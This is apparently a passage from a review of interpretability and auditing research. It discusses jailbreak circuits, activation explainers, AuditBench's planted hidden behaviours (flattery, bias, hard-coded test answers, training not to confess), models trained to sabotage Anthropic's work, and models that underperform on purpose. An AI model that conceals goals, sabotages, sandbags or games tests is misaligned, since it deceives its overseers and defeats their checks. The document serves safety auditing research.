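Almost anything that displaces "Sure" reduces the attacks' success, and a random token reduces it by 30%. The ablation reduces it by up to 80%, according to the paper's summary, and the additional 50 points are good evidence that the circuit matters. The evidence for hacking requests is weaker, because the difference between 28% and 36% is only four of the 50 test prompts. Removing a random 5% of the connections would have been a more demanding comparison.

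The circuit also has not passed the specificity check. When the model wrote whole answers without the circuit, they were nonsense, and its first tokens were nearly always the same. Mehrbod and colleagues did not test ordinary tasks. A security engineer therefore could not repair the model by deleting the circuit, or use the method as an alarm without first measuring how it responds to harmless requests.

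*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with a smaller intervention on the same model. Of the 30 attacks the researchers tried, four worked, and switching off the three most important features stopped none of them. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks depend on pathways spread through the model. Four attacks are too few to establish this, but the result fits with a circuit of 80,000 connections.

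### Asking what the activations mean

Instead of reading features or circuits, an auditor can have activations translated into text. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles, a later version of the idea, also answer questions in ordinary language, so an auditor could ask whether a model is trying to please someone other than the user. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic uses describe activations without being given a question.

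These explainers usually start as copies of the model under investigation. Copies tend to do better than other models, which suggests that a model already has some ability to interpret its own activations. In some experiments, researchers added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations, and the model could sometimes report this. But Barez and colleagues also cite a study that tested whether models could predict sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

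An explainer can produce a good answer by guessing. If the activations come from a conversation about a hospital, "the model is thinking about medicine" is a safe guess. According to the survey, one group showed that standard tests of these tools can be solved without access to the model's activations. Another found that activation-reading tools gave AI agents no advantage over reading the transcript when the agents had to predict what a model would do in changed circumstances.

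An auditor therefore needs to compare the explainer with another language model that sees only the text. If both give the same answer, the activations added nothing. The auditor can also plant a known concept in the activations to see whether the explainer reports it. Repeating the question with different settings catches unstable answers, but a single explainer can make the same mistake every time, so the auditor can also try a different one. The most demanding check is to change the activations based on the explainer's answer. If the explainer reports that a model is recommending films to raise its score, suppressing the matching pattern should stop the recommendations.

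### Do internal tools beat questioning?

AuditBench compares the methods on 56 models based on Llama 3.3. The researchers chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests, and passing off hard-coded test answers as working programs. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a stronger method, KTO, that also penalises confessions.

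The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. The group ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
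| Choosing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

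The averages hide large differences between faults. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the outside tools each raised this to 15. No internal tool helped the agent find another behaviour, which was giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and this led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

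Part of the problem was that the agent used its tools badly, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic puzzles and missed the fault. The outside techniques were no better than chatting until a helper used them systematically, so internal tools might also work better with more support or a more capable investigator.

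Questioning a model can also be enough to expose its hidden objective when the model makes little effort to conceal it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a blind test of Anthropic's acceptance procedure. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models without examining their internals. A researcher who read the results correctly identified all five models within two hours.

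The automated report alone exposed only one saboteur. Summaries of individual conversations had nearly always recorded the sabotage, but the tester left it out when condensing thousands of them into one report. None of the saboteurs was trained to conceal its behavior, and one even wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The case for internal tools is stronger when a model conceals more. In a separate auditing game, outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

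### Planted faults and natural ones

In all these tests, researchers planted the faults, usually by fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour. Earlier research found that such training leaves clear traces in the activations. A natural fault may build up from many sources and leave no such trace, so tools that examine a model's internals could do worse on real models than in a benchmark.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a hidden objective can also make auditing tools look worse than they are. They examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule about buying cars. The training had made the models worse at conversation and their written reasoning unlike the original model's. When the group planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models recovered much of what they had lost. The logit lens, a simple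 tool that converts activations from a middle layer into words as if they came from the last layer, improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability.

The effect was not consistent. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a model that answered medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with this racial bias, a tool similar to the logit lens detected more of the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy. Among models biased by the patient's gender, it detected less of the bias in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. Subtracting a fixed amount from benchmark results therefore cannot correct for the effect of planting. The group notes that its findings are correlations.

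The reply to this objection is that only planted faults have a known answer to check an audit against. AuditBench at least plants them in different ways, and its results show that a tool can succeed on one kind of model and fail on another. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

### False confidence

Failing to find a suspicious feature with a sparse autoencoder does not show that a model is sound. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values often share fewer than half of their features. Common features are fairly stable, but rare ones vary most, which makes it harder to find behaviour that a model seldom shows. A feature can also have gaps. For example, one that appears to detect words starting with "s" may stay inactive for "short" because a more specific feature represents that word instead. The list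 of features also omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and the hidden objectives in the feature atlas experiment were found in such a remainder.

Barez and colleagues accept these problems and recommend treating a set of features as one possible description of a model, not the true one. They want researchers to report how many features survive retraining and to compare results across several autoencoders. If each autoencoder had an independent 50% chance of finding a relevant feature, three would have an 87.5% chance of finding it between them, but would take three times as much compute. For an engineer who already knows what to look for, Barez and colleagues suggest a more direct method, such as a probe.

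They argue for looking inside a model because outside tests have gaps of their own. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. If a threat gets a model to break its rules, the transcript shows that the safeguard failed but not which part of the model was responsible. Even so, they call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

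A wrong explanation can do more harm than a missing one. In AuditBench, changing a model's activations to make it more honest often made it report faults it did not have, and the investigating agent wasted effort on these false leads. Automated explanations can also mislead, because a fluent report can look thorough while omitting whatever the language model missed. Barez and colleagues propose that experts check a random sample of such explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the system has flagged. They also propose testing the system on features that people already understand, so that every report can include an estimated error rate. AuditBench cannot measure how often the agent would find a fault in a sound model, because all 56 of its models have a planted fault.
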